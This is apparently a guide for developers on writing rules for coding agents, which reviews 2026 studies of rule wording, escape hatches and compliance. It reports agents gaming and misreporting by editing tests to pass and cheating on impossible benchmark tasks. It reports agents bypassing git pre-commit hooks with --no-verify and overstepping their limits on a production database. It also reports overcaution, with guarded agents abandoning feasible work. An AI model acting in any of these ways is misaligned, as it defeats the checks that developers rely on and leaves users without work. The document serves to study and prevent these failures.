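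| When | The situation in which the rule applies | The task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug. |
| DoNot | The action to avoid | Change the assertion to get past the failure. |
| Unless | Conditions that permit the same action | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test. |
| Instead | The smallest alternative that still serves the task | Fix the code and rerun the test. |
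| ApplyAt | The stage of work where the rule matters | Changing the project and validating the result. |

The form keeps the prohibition and adds an alternative. "When" and "Unless" limit the rule to cases where the forbidden action is a mistake. An escape hatch can go under "Instead", but the form has no separate place to say who receives a report or what happens to unfinished work. A developer using the form should add both.

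The failed runs came from an earlier project, *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026). *ABTest* collected 400 user-reported failures in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, broke them down into 47 patterns of work and 128 types of action, and combined those into 647 test cases. It ran the cases with small models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 possible anomalies, and human reviewers confirmed 642.

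AgentGuard used 461 of those 642 records to build its rules. For each one, it wrote a finding describing the context, the faulty action, the outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of work. The context became "When", the action became "DoNot" and the stage became "ApplyAt". It then wrote an "Instead" that avoided the bad outcome, and added an "Unless" if a task could legitimately require the same action. Next, it merged duplicates and folded specific rules into general ones, but only where the general rule didn't restrict any additional legitimate work. If two rules required different responses to seemingly the same action, it kept them separate or made their conditions more precise. Each remaining rule had to be based on evidence from a run, depend on something the agent could observe before acting, offer a clear alternative and not restrict legitimate work.

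This reduced 461 findings to 15 guardrails in five groups, including one for project changes and one for the filesystem and version control. The agent identifies the type of work an instruction involves, then loads only the relevant rules. AgentGuard only adds text to the prompt and does not block any action.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks they had kept out of the construction set. Each task had several steps, one of which was a planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 ran each task three times with the rules and three times without, 600 runs in all. Three people reviewed every run.

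| Outcome | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal, such as exceeding the task's scope or making an unsupported claim | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent refused or abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent succeeded on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

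The rules prevented many bad actions, and the share of fully successful runs rose by 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 21.7). Agents completed less legitimate work, but that fall could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. Unnecessary refusals are a clearer drawback. Reviewers judged that the rules had caused a loss of legitimate work in 55 of the 300 guarded runs, and Dai and Wang say the main remaining problem is that agents abandon feasible work after a guardrail applies. An instruction about the unfinished work is an obvious remedy to try. The rules added little time or expense, and the average cost per run rose only from $0.158 to $0.162.

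These figures don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because every task had a planted problem. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules. The tasks all used one repository and one small model, and came from the same collection as the failures the rules were based on. Most importantly for rule writing, Dai and Wang didn't compare their five-field rules with a plain list of bans, so the improvement could come from the alternatives, the exceptions, the way the system loads rules when they are relevant, or simply from having rules.

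### Editing tests to make them pass

Suppose the original rule is "Don't touch the tests". The outcome to protect is that a passing test shows the program behaves correctly, and the replacement action is to fix the code and rerun the test. That action doesn't meet the exclusion condition, because an agent can fix the code and also loosen the test. It also doesn't cover cases where the test is wrong. The rewritten rule therefore has to keep the tests unchanged and add a way out for those cases.

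The rewritten instruction also needs an exception. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, in which a test checked for old behavior that the task was meant to remove. The agent could either update the test, which was the correct solution, or redesign its code to preserve that behavior. A flat ban on editing tests would have ruled out the correct solution.

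The developer must decide who judges that a test is out of date. GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md*, based on an analysis of over 2,500 such files, has its testing agent never remove a failing test unless the user authorises it. This is the safest option but requires a person for every outdated test. A middle course is to let the agent update a test only when the task explicitly asks for the behavior that the test contradicts:

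> When a test fails, fix the code and rerun the test. Don't weaken, skip or delete the test, because we release any code that passes the tests. If the task explicitly asks for behavior that the test contradicts, update the test and quote that part of the task in your summary. If you think a test is wrong for any other reason, leave it failing and finish the rest of the task. Then name the test at the top of your summary and give your evidence.

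The escape hatch will conflict with any other line in the file that requires every test to pass before the agent finishes. The developer should delete that line or add the same exception to it.

Anthropic uses both a plain ban and an escape hatch for this problem. For work that spans several sessions, it suggests reminding the model that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", because doing so could hide missing or faulty features. This ban includes a reason but no exception or way out, while the sample about incorrect tests lets the model report them. A developer could reasonably use the ban for building features against tests that someone has already checked, and the escape hatch for working with an older test suite that may contain mistakes.

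### Skipping commit hooks

A commit is a saved set of changes in git. Before recording one, git can run a script called a pre-commit hook, which may check formatting or run tests. If the script fails, git refuses the commit. These hooks are separate from the harness hooks in Claude Code. The option `--no-verify` bypasses the pre-commit hook, according to git's documentation.

A ban on `--no-verify` is meant to ensure that every commit has passed the checks. It can be replaced with an instruction to fix whatever the hook reports and commit again with the hook running. An agent can't both run and skip the hook for the same commit, so this instruction rules out `--no-verify` whenever the agent can fix the problem.

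Sometimes an agent can't carry out the instructed action. In *Claude Code* (2025), a post on microservices.io, a developer describes a hook that ran all the tests and rejected any commit with disabled ones. Claude Code regularly bypassed it. In one case, integration tests were failing because of connection problems, and the agent looked for a way to disable the hook or fix the test. In another, the hook rejected a commit because it contained disabled tests, and the agent proposed removing the test files. Removing them would have satisfied both the hook and a rule to commit only when the hook passes, but it would have defeated the purpose of both. It therefore helps to check a replacement instruction against the intended outcome as well as the forbidden action.

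Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to stop AI agents from bypassing pre-commit hooks* offers a rule that bans `--no-verify`, its short form `-n` and equivalents, and tells the agent to fix the underlying issue. If the hook is "genuinely broken", the agent should repair it in a separate commit. This is a real way out, and the separate commit makes the repair easy to review. But it also lets the agent decide that a check is broken and then change it. A more cautious version leaves the hook alone:

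> Commit with the pre-commit hook running. If the hook fails, fix the cause in the code and commit again, leaving the hook and all existing tests in place. Never use `--no-verify` or `-n`, because nobody else checks the code before the nightly release. If you can't fix the cause, for example because the test database is unreachable, leave the changes uncommitted. Carry on with any work that doesn't need the commit, and copy the hook's error message into your final summary.

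Even a well-written rule may not be enough to stop an agent from bypassing hooks. The handbook cites a report that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, did so in six consecutive commits despite identical instructions. The handbook therefore treats the written rule as a minimum and also has the harness block the option to bypass hooks.

### Adding dependencies

A dependency is an outside package that a program needs to run. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules that includes "Do not install new dependencies unless absolutely necessary". The exception lets the agent judge whether a package is necessary, and an agent that has already chosen one is likely to conclude that it is.

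Rules about dependencies can ensure that someone has reviewed every package in a project, or that the project's records of its packages stay consistent. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, praises the context file of Kubo, a Go program, for protecting this consistency. The file directs agents to use the project's own `make mod_tidy` command instead of `go mod tidy`, because three sets of dependencies have to stay synchronised. This is a good positive directive with a good reason, but it doesn't limit which packages an agent adds. Osmani's rule about package-lock.json has the same limit, since an agent can use `npm install` to add an unwanted package.

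To protect the review, the replacement should be to build with what the project already has. "Use existing packages" fails the exclusion condition because an agent can use them and add another. "Use only existing packages" passes if existing packages are sufficient, but sometimes they aren't, or the alternative is worse than a new dependency. An agent that writes its own encryption code to avoid adding a package has followed the rule and probably made the program less secure. The escape hatch should cover both cases:

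> Use only the standard library and the packages already in package.json. Every new package needs a licence and security review, so a maintainer decides whether to add one. If the task needs something these packages can't do, or you would have to write your own encryption to avoid a new package, leave that part undone and complete everything that doesn't depend on it. In your summary, name the package you would add and explain what it is for. Once a maintainer approves a package by name, add it with `npm install`.

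GitHub takes a similar approach with less text. Its template sorts rules into things the agent should always do, ask about first or never do, and puts adding dependencies under "ask first". That works well when someone is there to answer. In an unattended run, the longer rule at least lets the agent complete the rest of the task.

### Changing a production database

The original rule, "Leave the production database alone", is meant to ensure that live data survives and that a person has reviewed any change to it. An agent with a legitimate reason to change a database usually needs to add a column or table for a new feature. Developers normally do this with a migration, a script that changes the database's structure and can be tested on a copy first. Osmani's sample file requires agents to generate migrations with Alembic, a tool for Python projects, instead of writing them by hand.

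"Write a migration" fails the exclusion condition because an agent can write one and then run it on the live database. The replacement instruction has to make the agent stop before the live run and leave that step to someone else.

Anthropic has two sample prompts that could serve as templates. The first, written for Claude Opus 4.6, encourages local, reversible actions but has the model ask the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. Examples include dropping database tables and force-pushing, which overwrites shared code history. The model can go ahead once the user agrees. The prompt also tells the model not to bypass safety checks to get past an obstacle.

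The second sample, for agents that handle payments, is stricter. The model must never send a payment, even when a person says they have checked and approved it. Instead, the prompt tells it to "prepare the payment request and leave the release to a person". For payments, this rule overrides the one about asking first.

The payment sample is the better model for a production database. An agent that may act after approval has to judge whether a message counts as approval, and Cuadros and Maiga's agent got this wrong. An agent that only prepares the change never has to make that judgment, though a person must do a little more work for each change. For a development database that the team can rebuild in minutes, it makes more sense to let the agent ask first or even act freely.

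Anthropic also explains how the payment rule depends on the agent's tools, and the same three cases apply to databases. If the agent must never pay, it should have a tool that queues payments for a person to release and no tool that moves money. If its only payment tool waits for a person's approval, the rule also blocks payment requests, because the agent can only make them by calling that tool. The developer should then add a separate tool for queuing requests. If the agent is supposed to send payments, the developer should remove the ban and have a person approve each call.

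For a database, the rewritten rule might be:

> Make every change to the database structure as an Alembic migration and run it on the development database. Never run anything that changes production data, with any tool, even if someone tells you it is approved, because we can't recover orders placed since the last backup. Put the migration, the test output and the steps for undoing it in a pull request, and leave the production run to the on-call engineer. If you can't test the migration without production access, explain in the pull request what is missing and finish the rest of the task.

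A pull request is a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review. The phrase "with any tool" makes the ban cover every route, unlike the git rule at PocketOS, which covered only one. But Anthropic points out that its payment prompt guides the model and "doesn't enforce anything", and the same is true of this rule, so an agent that must not write to production should not have a password that lets it do so.

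### When a plain ban is better

Some prohibitions don't need a replacement, because the forbidden action serves no legitimate goal. An agent never needs to commit a password to finish a task properly, so "Never commit secrets" needs little added to it. The same applies to prohibitions on changing directories of third-party code that someone else maintains. GitHub found "Never commit secrets" to be the most common helpful constraint in the files it analysed, though it based that judgment on reading the files, not on an experiment.

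A plain ban is also better if the positive version would create extra work. "Do not refactor unrelated code" creates no work for an agent that is fixing a bug in one function. "Improve only the code that your task concerns" could lead the same agent to make improvements beyond the fix. Zhang and colleagues found modest evidence for this concern when they removed rules one at a time from a file of 18 and measured the pass rate on 35 tasks. Removing the ban on unrelated refactoring lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, while the four rules whose removal raised it by more than 5 points were all positive, such as "follow code style". Only the refactoring result was statistically significant by itself, and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The experiment also didn't measure whether agents followed the rules.

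Bans work poorly for matters of degree. No fixed limit on comments suits every file, so Anthropic replaced its ban with a standard that varies with the surrounding code. Bans also need review as models change. Many prompts still have rules against bullet points and bold type because earlier models overused them. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, so Anthropic now advises developers to delete those rules or replace them with guidance on when formatting is appropriate.

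## Does positive wording make agents comply?

Three experiments from 2026 give seemingly conflicting evidence on whether developers should word rules for coding agents positively. In the first, rewording a rule from negative to positive raised one model's compliance from 17% to 72%. In the second, the three rules that helped an agent were all bans, and the four that hurt it were all positive. In the third, agents broke rules that require an action only slightly more often than rules that limit one.

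Most of the conflict between the three experiments comes from differences in what they varied and measured. But none of them compared a prohibition with a positive directive written to replace it, which is the change developers usually have in mind.

### The same requirement in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues varied only the wording of a rule that requires the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function the agent adds or changes. They wrote the rule in four styles and added one version at a time as the last line of the context file for 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories. Two Claude models ran the tasks in Claude Code, and two open models ran them in the qwen-code harness. Each model did every task three times with each version, for a total of 4,128 sessions. A session counted as compliant only if every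 function the agent had added or changed had the comment.

| Style | Wording (shortened) | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "Add the comment … of every Python function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Explanatory | The same, plus "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
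| Conditional | "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment …" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibitive | "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment …" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The comment is a good test because agents don't write it by default. McMillan (2026) used the same marker earlier in TypeScript projects, in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Without the rule, it never appeared in 1,669 observations of functions that agents had written or changed. Almost all the compliance in the table must therefore come from the rule.

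Opus 5's compliance rate was 7 points higher with the prescriptive wording than with the prohibitive one, a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet 5's was 54 points higher, and the prescriptive wording had the higher rate on every task where the two differed. gpt-oss-120b also complied significantly less often with the prohibitive wording, though it rarely followed any version. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed any of them.

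The label "prohibitive" is misleading, however, because "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" is a requirement in negative wording, like "never finish a contract change without running the script". An agent could obey it by leaving every function alone instead of adding the comment, but this doesn't seem to have happened. Tsuchida and colleagues dropped 74 sessions with the prohibitive wording because the agent had changed no Python function, and nearly as many, 72, with the prescriptive wording.

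The four texts therefore have the same content, and the experiment compares different ways of requesting an action. It doesn't test a true prohibition, such as a ban on editing generated files, so the 54-point gap doesn't show whether rewording "leave the production database alone" as a positive instruction would help.

The scoring also magnifies small differences. Suppose an agent marks 95% of functions under one wording of the rule and 85% under another, and each session changes ten functions. If the agent's decisions are independent, it will mark all ten functions in about 60% of sessions under the first wording (0.95¹⁰) and 20% under the second (0.85¹⁰). A 10-point difference per function becomes a 40-point difference per session. Scoring whole sessions is right for a rule that is worthless unless the agent always follows it, but the wording may only modestly affect each decision.

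### Whether negation is what matters

Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one text for each style, so a gap between two styles could come from something else about the two sentences, such as their length or the order of the words. An experiment outside programming tried many more wordings. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for short answers with an exact number of words, N, and kept everything but the wording of that requirement fixed. These are the results for 11 models on 100 tasks:

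| Wording | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

"Do not fail to answer" did as well as the plain command, which suggests that negation itself was not the problem. A follow-up with nine of the models compared positive sentences with each other. The plain command scored 54.9%, a longer version 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" 36.7%. That last score was close to the 33.8% these models got with the worst wording in the table.

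Every wording Zhan and colleagues tried that contains the phrase "exactly N words" scored at least 46.9%, and every wording without it scored 40.8% or less. Perhaps models do better when the sentence states the desired result directly, and adding a negative word does little harm. The paper didn't test this simpler explanation.

Which wording works better also depends on the task. When the task was to use a given keyword exactly once, the positive wording scored 77.4% and the "avoid" wording 44.3%. When it was to answer in JSON with no extra text, the "avoid" wording scored highest, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

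The coding experiment fits the idea that directness matters. On Sonnet 5, the two wordings that open with "Add the comment" did best. The conditional wording, which gives the same command after an opening clause, came third, and the prohibitive wording, which contains no command to add anything, came last. The experiment tested only one sentence per style, so this explanation remains a guess, but it suggests checking whether a rule states the wanted action plainly and early before counting its negatives.

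### Reasons and conditions

Adding a reason to the rule made no difference to compliance on Opus 5, lowered it from 71.6% to 49.4% on Sonnet 5, and raised it from 6.7% to 20.4% on gpt-oss-120b.

This doesn't contradict the advice to give reasons, which is mainly meant for situations the developer didn't foresee. A rule that requires a fixed comment on every function leaves nothing to interpret, so the agent has no use for the reason. A fair test would use a rule that requires judgment, such as one about which data an agent may change. Developers shouldn't expect a reason to raise compliance with a mechanical rule, and on some models a reason may lower compliance.

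Conditional wording did worse than prescriptive and explanatory wording on the three models where style made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent must first judge whether its action meets the condition, so it overlooks the rule more easily. But the prescriptive rule contains the same condition, in the words "every Python function you add or modify". The two rules differ in where the condition appears and whether it is phrased as a condition.

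The result is hard to apply to escape hatches, which are conditional by nature. "If you think a test is wrong, leave it failing and report it" can't apply to every test. A developer could still put the action first, as in "leave a test failing and report it if you think the test is wrong", but these studies did not test whether that helps. The result more firmly supports avoiding unnecessary conditions, so a rule that applies to every change the agent makes should use "every" instead of "if".

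### Bans, directives and the pass rate

Zhang and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, to write bans and be suspicious of positive directives. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. They kept only the tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, because rules can't make much difference on tasks it always or never solves.

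The advice comes mainly from their experiment on removing rules one at a time. With all 18 rules in place, the agent passed 65.7% of the 35 tasks. Removing any of seven rules changed that by more than 5 percentage points:

| Rule removed | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | −20.0 |
| Do not install new dependencies | −8.6 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | −5.7 |
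| Preserve backward compatibility | +8.6 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | +11.4 |
| Read the existing test files | +14.3 |
| Follow the existing code style | +14.3 |

All three bans helped and none of the four directives did, and the paper reports p = 0.029 for this split. There are 35 ways to choose three rules from seven, and only one of them consists of the three bans. If wording made no difference, the chance of this split would therefore be 1/35, or 0.029.

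This assumes that all seven rules really helped or hurt, which is doubtful. One task is worth 2.9 points, so the ban on modifying unrelated files counts as helpful because of a net change of two tasks. With a stricter cut-off of 7 points, six rules remain and p rises to 1/15, or 0.067. At 10 points, only the refactoring ban and three of the directives remain, and p is 1/4. A test that used the size of each effect instead of a cut-off gave a p of about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues report all of this and call the pattern suggestive.

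The calculation also leaves out the 11 rules with smaller effects. Two of these were bans, one on unrequested documentation and formatting changes and the other on changing the build configuration. Removing either one raised the number of tasks passed by one. So three of the five bans seemed to help and none clearly hurt, while nine of the 13 positive rules did almost nothing.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave the agent ten rules of one type at a time and tested it on 58 tasks. The pass rate was 63.8% with rules about tools and process, such as running the tests before committing, and 60.3% with safety rules, the group that contains the bans. The differences between the types were not significant, but if bans were reliably better, one would expect the safety rules to have the highest pass rate.

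#### What happened to the dependency rule

The researchers also tested each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. The ban on installing dependencies, one of the three helpful rules in the first experiment, was among the three worst in this one. With only that rule in its file, the agent failed 4 of the 17 tasks.

The claim that the ban is harmful by itself is no better supported. When the agent repeated the same 17 tasks with no rules, it failed 2 of them. At that failure rate, a rule with no effect has roughly a 13% chance of appearing to break four or more tasks, so we would expect two or three of the 18 rules to do so by chance, and three did. The dependency rule probably changed places because both experiments were too small to measure its effect.

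#### Random rules and long files

Carefully chosen rules helped Claude Code no more than random ones. It passed 50.0% of the 58 tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either a curated set or three rule files that the researchers had picked at random from other projects. Rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any sensible set of instructions makes the agent work more carefully, whatever the instructions ask for.

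It isn't clear that the rules helped at all, so the tie between random and curated rules may only mean that neither did much to the pass rate. None of the seven rule sets the researchers tried was significantly better than having no rules. Their evidence that rules help is that all seven beat the baseline, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008) if the comparisons were independent. But all seven used the same baseline, with one run per task, so an unlucky baseline would make every rule set look good. In their next experiment, the researchers ran the same no-rule condition three times, and it averaged 60.3%, which is higher than four of the seven rule sets scored.

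The next experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. Pass rates stayed between 59% and 67%, with 66.7% for 50 rules. Which rules the researchers drew made more difference than how many, and pass rates for different single rules differed by up to 17 points. Long rule files therefore don't seem to stop an agent from fixing bugs, though the experiment didn't check whether the agent followed the rules.

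McMillan did check compliance, using a single rule in files of different lengths. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines did not detectably reduce compliance. Changing the rule's position in the file or adding a second file that contradicted the rule made no detectable difference either. This is evidence against the common belief that agents overlook rules in long files, at least up to 500 lines. But most of the extra lines were ordinary project information, and 500 lines of competing rules might have a different effect.

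With each additional function the agent wrote during the session, the odds that it would add the comment fell by about 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed this during the analysis and hadn't set out to test it. If it holds up, a developer whose agent forgets a rule should look at how much work the agent does in one session before trimming the file.

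#### Why bans may suit this benchmark

The tests in SWE-bench Verified check whether a bug is gone, so a small, targeted patch is enough. A ban on unrelated refactoring keeps the agent close to such a patch. The instructions "follow the existing code style" and "handle edge cases" add work that mostly doesn't help the agent pass the tests and gives it more chances to break something.

A team may want that work even if the agent passes slightly fewer tests. Nobody measured how often the agent obeyed, so the results are only evidence about which rules help it pass tests. They don't show that agents are more likely to follow a ban than a directive.

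### Rules that demand an action and rules that limit one

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured compliance rule by rule in *Harness-IF*. They gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with several turns and 25 to 35 rules, and ran every model on every task three times. The rules were in a project file such as AGENTS.md, the system prompt, the user's request or the descriptions of the agent's tools. 256 different rules were judged at least once, and overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across models.

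Agents broke rules that require an action or a minimum amount of something only slightly more often (23.8% of cases) than rules that forbid an action or set a maximum (20.8%). The first kind accounted for 77% of all failures, mainly because the rule sets gave agents more than three times as many chances to break them.

These rules differ in what they require as well as in wording. A ban on creating cache files may be easier or harder to follow than a demand for a summary in a certain format, for reasons unrelated to its being a ban. A developer therefore can't use the 3-point gap to predict what will happen if they reword either rule.

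The same caution applies to the figures for conditional rules. Huang and colleagues found that agents followed rules that apply only under a condition 79.7% of the time, against 76.0% for plain demands and bans. Those rules differed in content, whereas the penalty that Tsuchida and colleagues found for "if" came from an earlier experiment that put the same content into conditional grammar. Agents can therefore be good at following conditional rules and still do better when a rule avoids an unnecessary "if".

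The verdicts are a weak point. GPT-5.2, a language model, helped produce about 87% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again and agreed on only 62% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. That is 0.16 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with a related version of the automated judge 69% of the time. A judge that is slightly better at detecting forbidden actions than omitted ones, or the reverse, could easily produce a 3-point difference or hide a larger one.

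An average failure rate also hides how much bans vary. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents issues to fix in open-source projects with rules about AI-written code. When a project banned such code entirely, no agent declined to contribute. Agents rarely opened the policy file, so the researchers also copied the ban into AGENTS.md. Three of the four agents still never declined, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. Copying in a rule about disclosing AI use worked far better for some of the same agents, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37% to 77%.

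This ban forbids the task the user has just assigned, so it is an extreme case of a prohibition that leaves no allowed way to finish. It therefore doesn't show that agents generally follow demands and ignore bans. A ban on refactoring unrelated code is also worded negatively, but it doesn't get in the way of the task.

### Rules that go against the default

*Harness-IF* has a more useful result about which rules agents break, because Huang and colleagues looked separately at against-default rules. To identify them, the researchers ran tasks without the rule in question on nine versions of various models. If at least five of the nine did something other than what the rule asks, they labelled it an against-default rule. They then calculated accuracy on those rules alone:

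against-default accuracy = verdicts in which the agent followed an against-default rule ÷ all verdicts on against-default rules

For all 12 models, accuracy was lower on the against-default rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points and by 5.8 on average. The difference between the against-default rules and the other rules is larger, because the full set includes the against-default rules, which make up about 52% of the verdicts. The 5.8-point gap is therefore only about 48% of the difference between the two kinds of rule, which is about 12 points.

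The language-model judge matters less here, since the same comparison on verdicts that a program could check gave an average gap of 13.1 points, again in the same direction for every model. The labels are less reliable, because only 44% of the against-default verdicts were labeled using runs without the rule. Most of the others were labeled using people's judgment of what models do by default, and for 9% the origin of the label is unknown.

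Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found a similar difference with another method. Tang gave 11 models programming tasks with six rules each, written in full sentences, in short phrases or as a line of compressed tags such as "[!D]NO DND LIB", which bans libraries for drag-and-drop. The form had no detectable effect on compliance, but the content of the rules did. Models followed conventional rules more than 99% of the time. Compliance with rules chosen to oppose their usual approach was about 9 percentage points lower on average, and models broke some of those rules in every run. The models were not working as agents, and most of the failures concerned web page styling. Still, compressing a rule into tags changes its wording much more than adding or removing "not", and it affected compliance less than whether the rule went against the model's habits.

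This also fits Rana's finding that the more likely a model is to use a word without a ban, the more often a ban on that word fails. A rule that goes against the model's default behavior is hard to follow whether it demands or forbids something. Developers can therefore better decide which rules need attention by checking which ones go against the default than by sorting them into positive and negative.

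In the real projects that Voria and colleagues studied, agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one set of changes. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions every time they applied and never followed 37.3%. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the cases where it applied.

Some of that split comes from small samples, because half of the instructions applied to no more than three sets of changes. When the researchers kept only instructions that applied to at least five, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. Measurement errors may explain more of the split. A language model wrote the scripts that checked compliance, and when a researcher reviewed 94 of them, only 71% checked the right thing. The most common mistake was to treat an example from the context file as a literal requirement,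 which can make an agent appear to break a rule it has followed. Other scripts reported compliance when there was nothing to check. If an agent seems never to follow an instruction, it is therefore worth examining the check as well as the wording.

The study can't measure the effect of the instructions because it had no comparable changes made without them. Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), but perhaps only because the implementation rules were closer to what they would have done anyway. Voria and colleagues also didn't compare positive with negative rules. They recommend one concrete action per rule, imperative phrasing, and no vague qualifiers such as "when appropriate". This advice is sensible, but they based it on reading how people write context files and didn't test whether rules written that way get better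 results.

### Why the results differ

The three main experiments can all be right, because they answer different questions.

| Experiment | What varied | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchida and colleagues | The wording of one requirement | Compliance rate | A direct command did best or close to it on Claude models. |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which rules were in the file | Pass rate | Some bans may help and some directives may hurt. |
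| Huang and colleagues | The content of many rules | Compliance rate | Demands and limits fail about equally often. Against-default rules fail more. |

Changing "never write code that departs from our style" to "follow our code style" could raise compliance, as the first experiment suggests. The second experiment suggests that the same rule could also lower the pass rate, and the drop might be larger the better the agent obeys it. A developer can use the second result to decide whether to have the rule, and the first to decide how to word it.

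Model strength explains part of the remaining difference. The best and worst wordings were 14 points apart on Opus 5 and 54 points apart on Sonnet 5, the less capable of the two. The two open models rarely followed any version, possibly in part because of their harness, so wording had little room to matter. An experiment on a strong model could therefore find a small effect of wording even if one on a middling model finds a large effect.

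But bad wording can reduce compliance even in strong models. In the word-count experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of 11 models with the plain command but fifth when the instruction was "Use no word count except N". *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the verb in a regulation, outside coding, and found differences that had little to do with capability. With the weakest enforcement, Grok complied in all 25 runs when the text said "expects" but in only 8% when it said "recommends". GPT-OSS complied every time with all seven verbs tested, even though a model from the same family almost completely ignored the comment rule in qwen-code. How much wording matters depends on the combination of model, harness and rule. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or later models, so their percentages don't show how often such models comply.

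### Which advice survives

The best-supported advice is that a rule requiring an action should command it directly, with the action near the start. For example, "Run the script after every contract change" is better than "never finish a contract change without running the script". This kind of change made a very large difference on Sonnet 5, and on the other models tested the direct command did no worse than the negative one. The rule should also be worded as a command rather than a recommendation, since "we recommend running the script" may be enough for one model and have no effect on another.

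There is much less evidence on true prohibitions. These studies give no reason to delete a ban and leave only its positive replacement. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) offers some indirect support for adding an alternative to the ban. In its tests, models played people with a certain trait, such as a taste for risk, and the trait spilled over into answers where it didn't belong. An instruction that gave the model a default for those other answers contained the problem in 14 of 18 test conditions, while an instruction that only ruled the trait out did so in 5. Playing a character is very different from editing code, but the result suggests that when a ban fails, the model may need an alternative action, which rephrasing the ban won't provide by itself.

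The evidence doesn't justify preferring bans across the board, because it comes from a handful of rules and one measure of success. The clearest support is for a single ban on unrelated refactoring, which is easy to include and worth trying on bug fixes. There is some reason to doubt the value of general directives such as "handle edge cases", mainly because a capable agent may already follow them without being told. Developers can drop such a directive if removing it changes nothing they care about.

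For an ordinary prohibition with an obvious alternative, the most defensible form is still to state both the ban and the action to take, as Microsoft's line about generated files does. The developer then doesn't have to guess which of the two makes the agent comply.

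## Does an escape hatch stop agents from breaking the rules?

An escape hatch only matters when an agent can't finish a task within the rules. Such cases are uncommon in ordinary work, and it is often hard to tell whether the agent cheated or misunderstood the request. Researchers have therefore built impossible tasks, in which the tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass such a task only by cheating, so it should leave the test failing and report the contradiction.

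On these tasks, giving GPT-5 a clear way to stop reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's cheating fell much less. In a later experiment with a newer model, a one-sentence ban was enough to end nearly all the cheating. The main drawback of an escape hatch is that an agent allowed to stop may also stop on work it should have done.

### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

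*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, whose self-contained problems each need one function, and SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks involve whole projects. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected result with a wrong one, so a test of a prime-number function might assert that 7 is not prime. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the same input has to produce two different outputs.

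The researchers then ran each altered SWE-bench test on the known correct fix and on the unrepaired code. An impossible test should fail both times, so they discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that passed at least once, which left 349 tasks. They didn't check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that collection has no standard solutions.

Agents could read and edit the tests. They could also submit up to ten times, and after each attempt the harness told them which tests had failed. The measure is simple:

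cheating rate = impossible tasks passed ÷ impossible tasks attempted

No pass can be honest, so nobody has to judge whether one was. But a low cheating rate doesn't mean the agent did the right thing, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that reports the faulty test.

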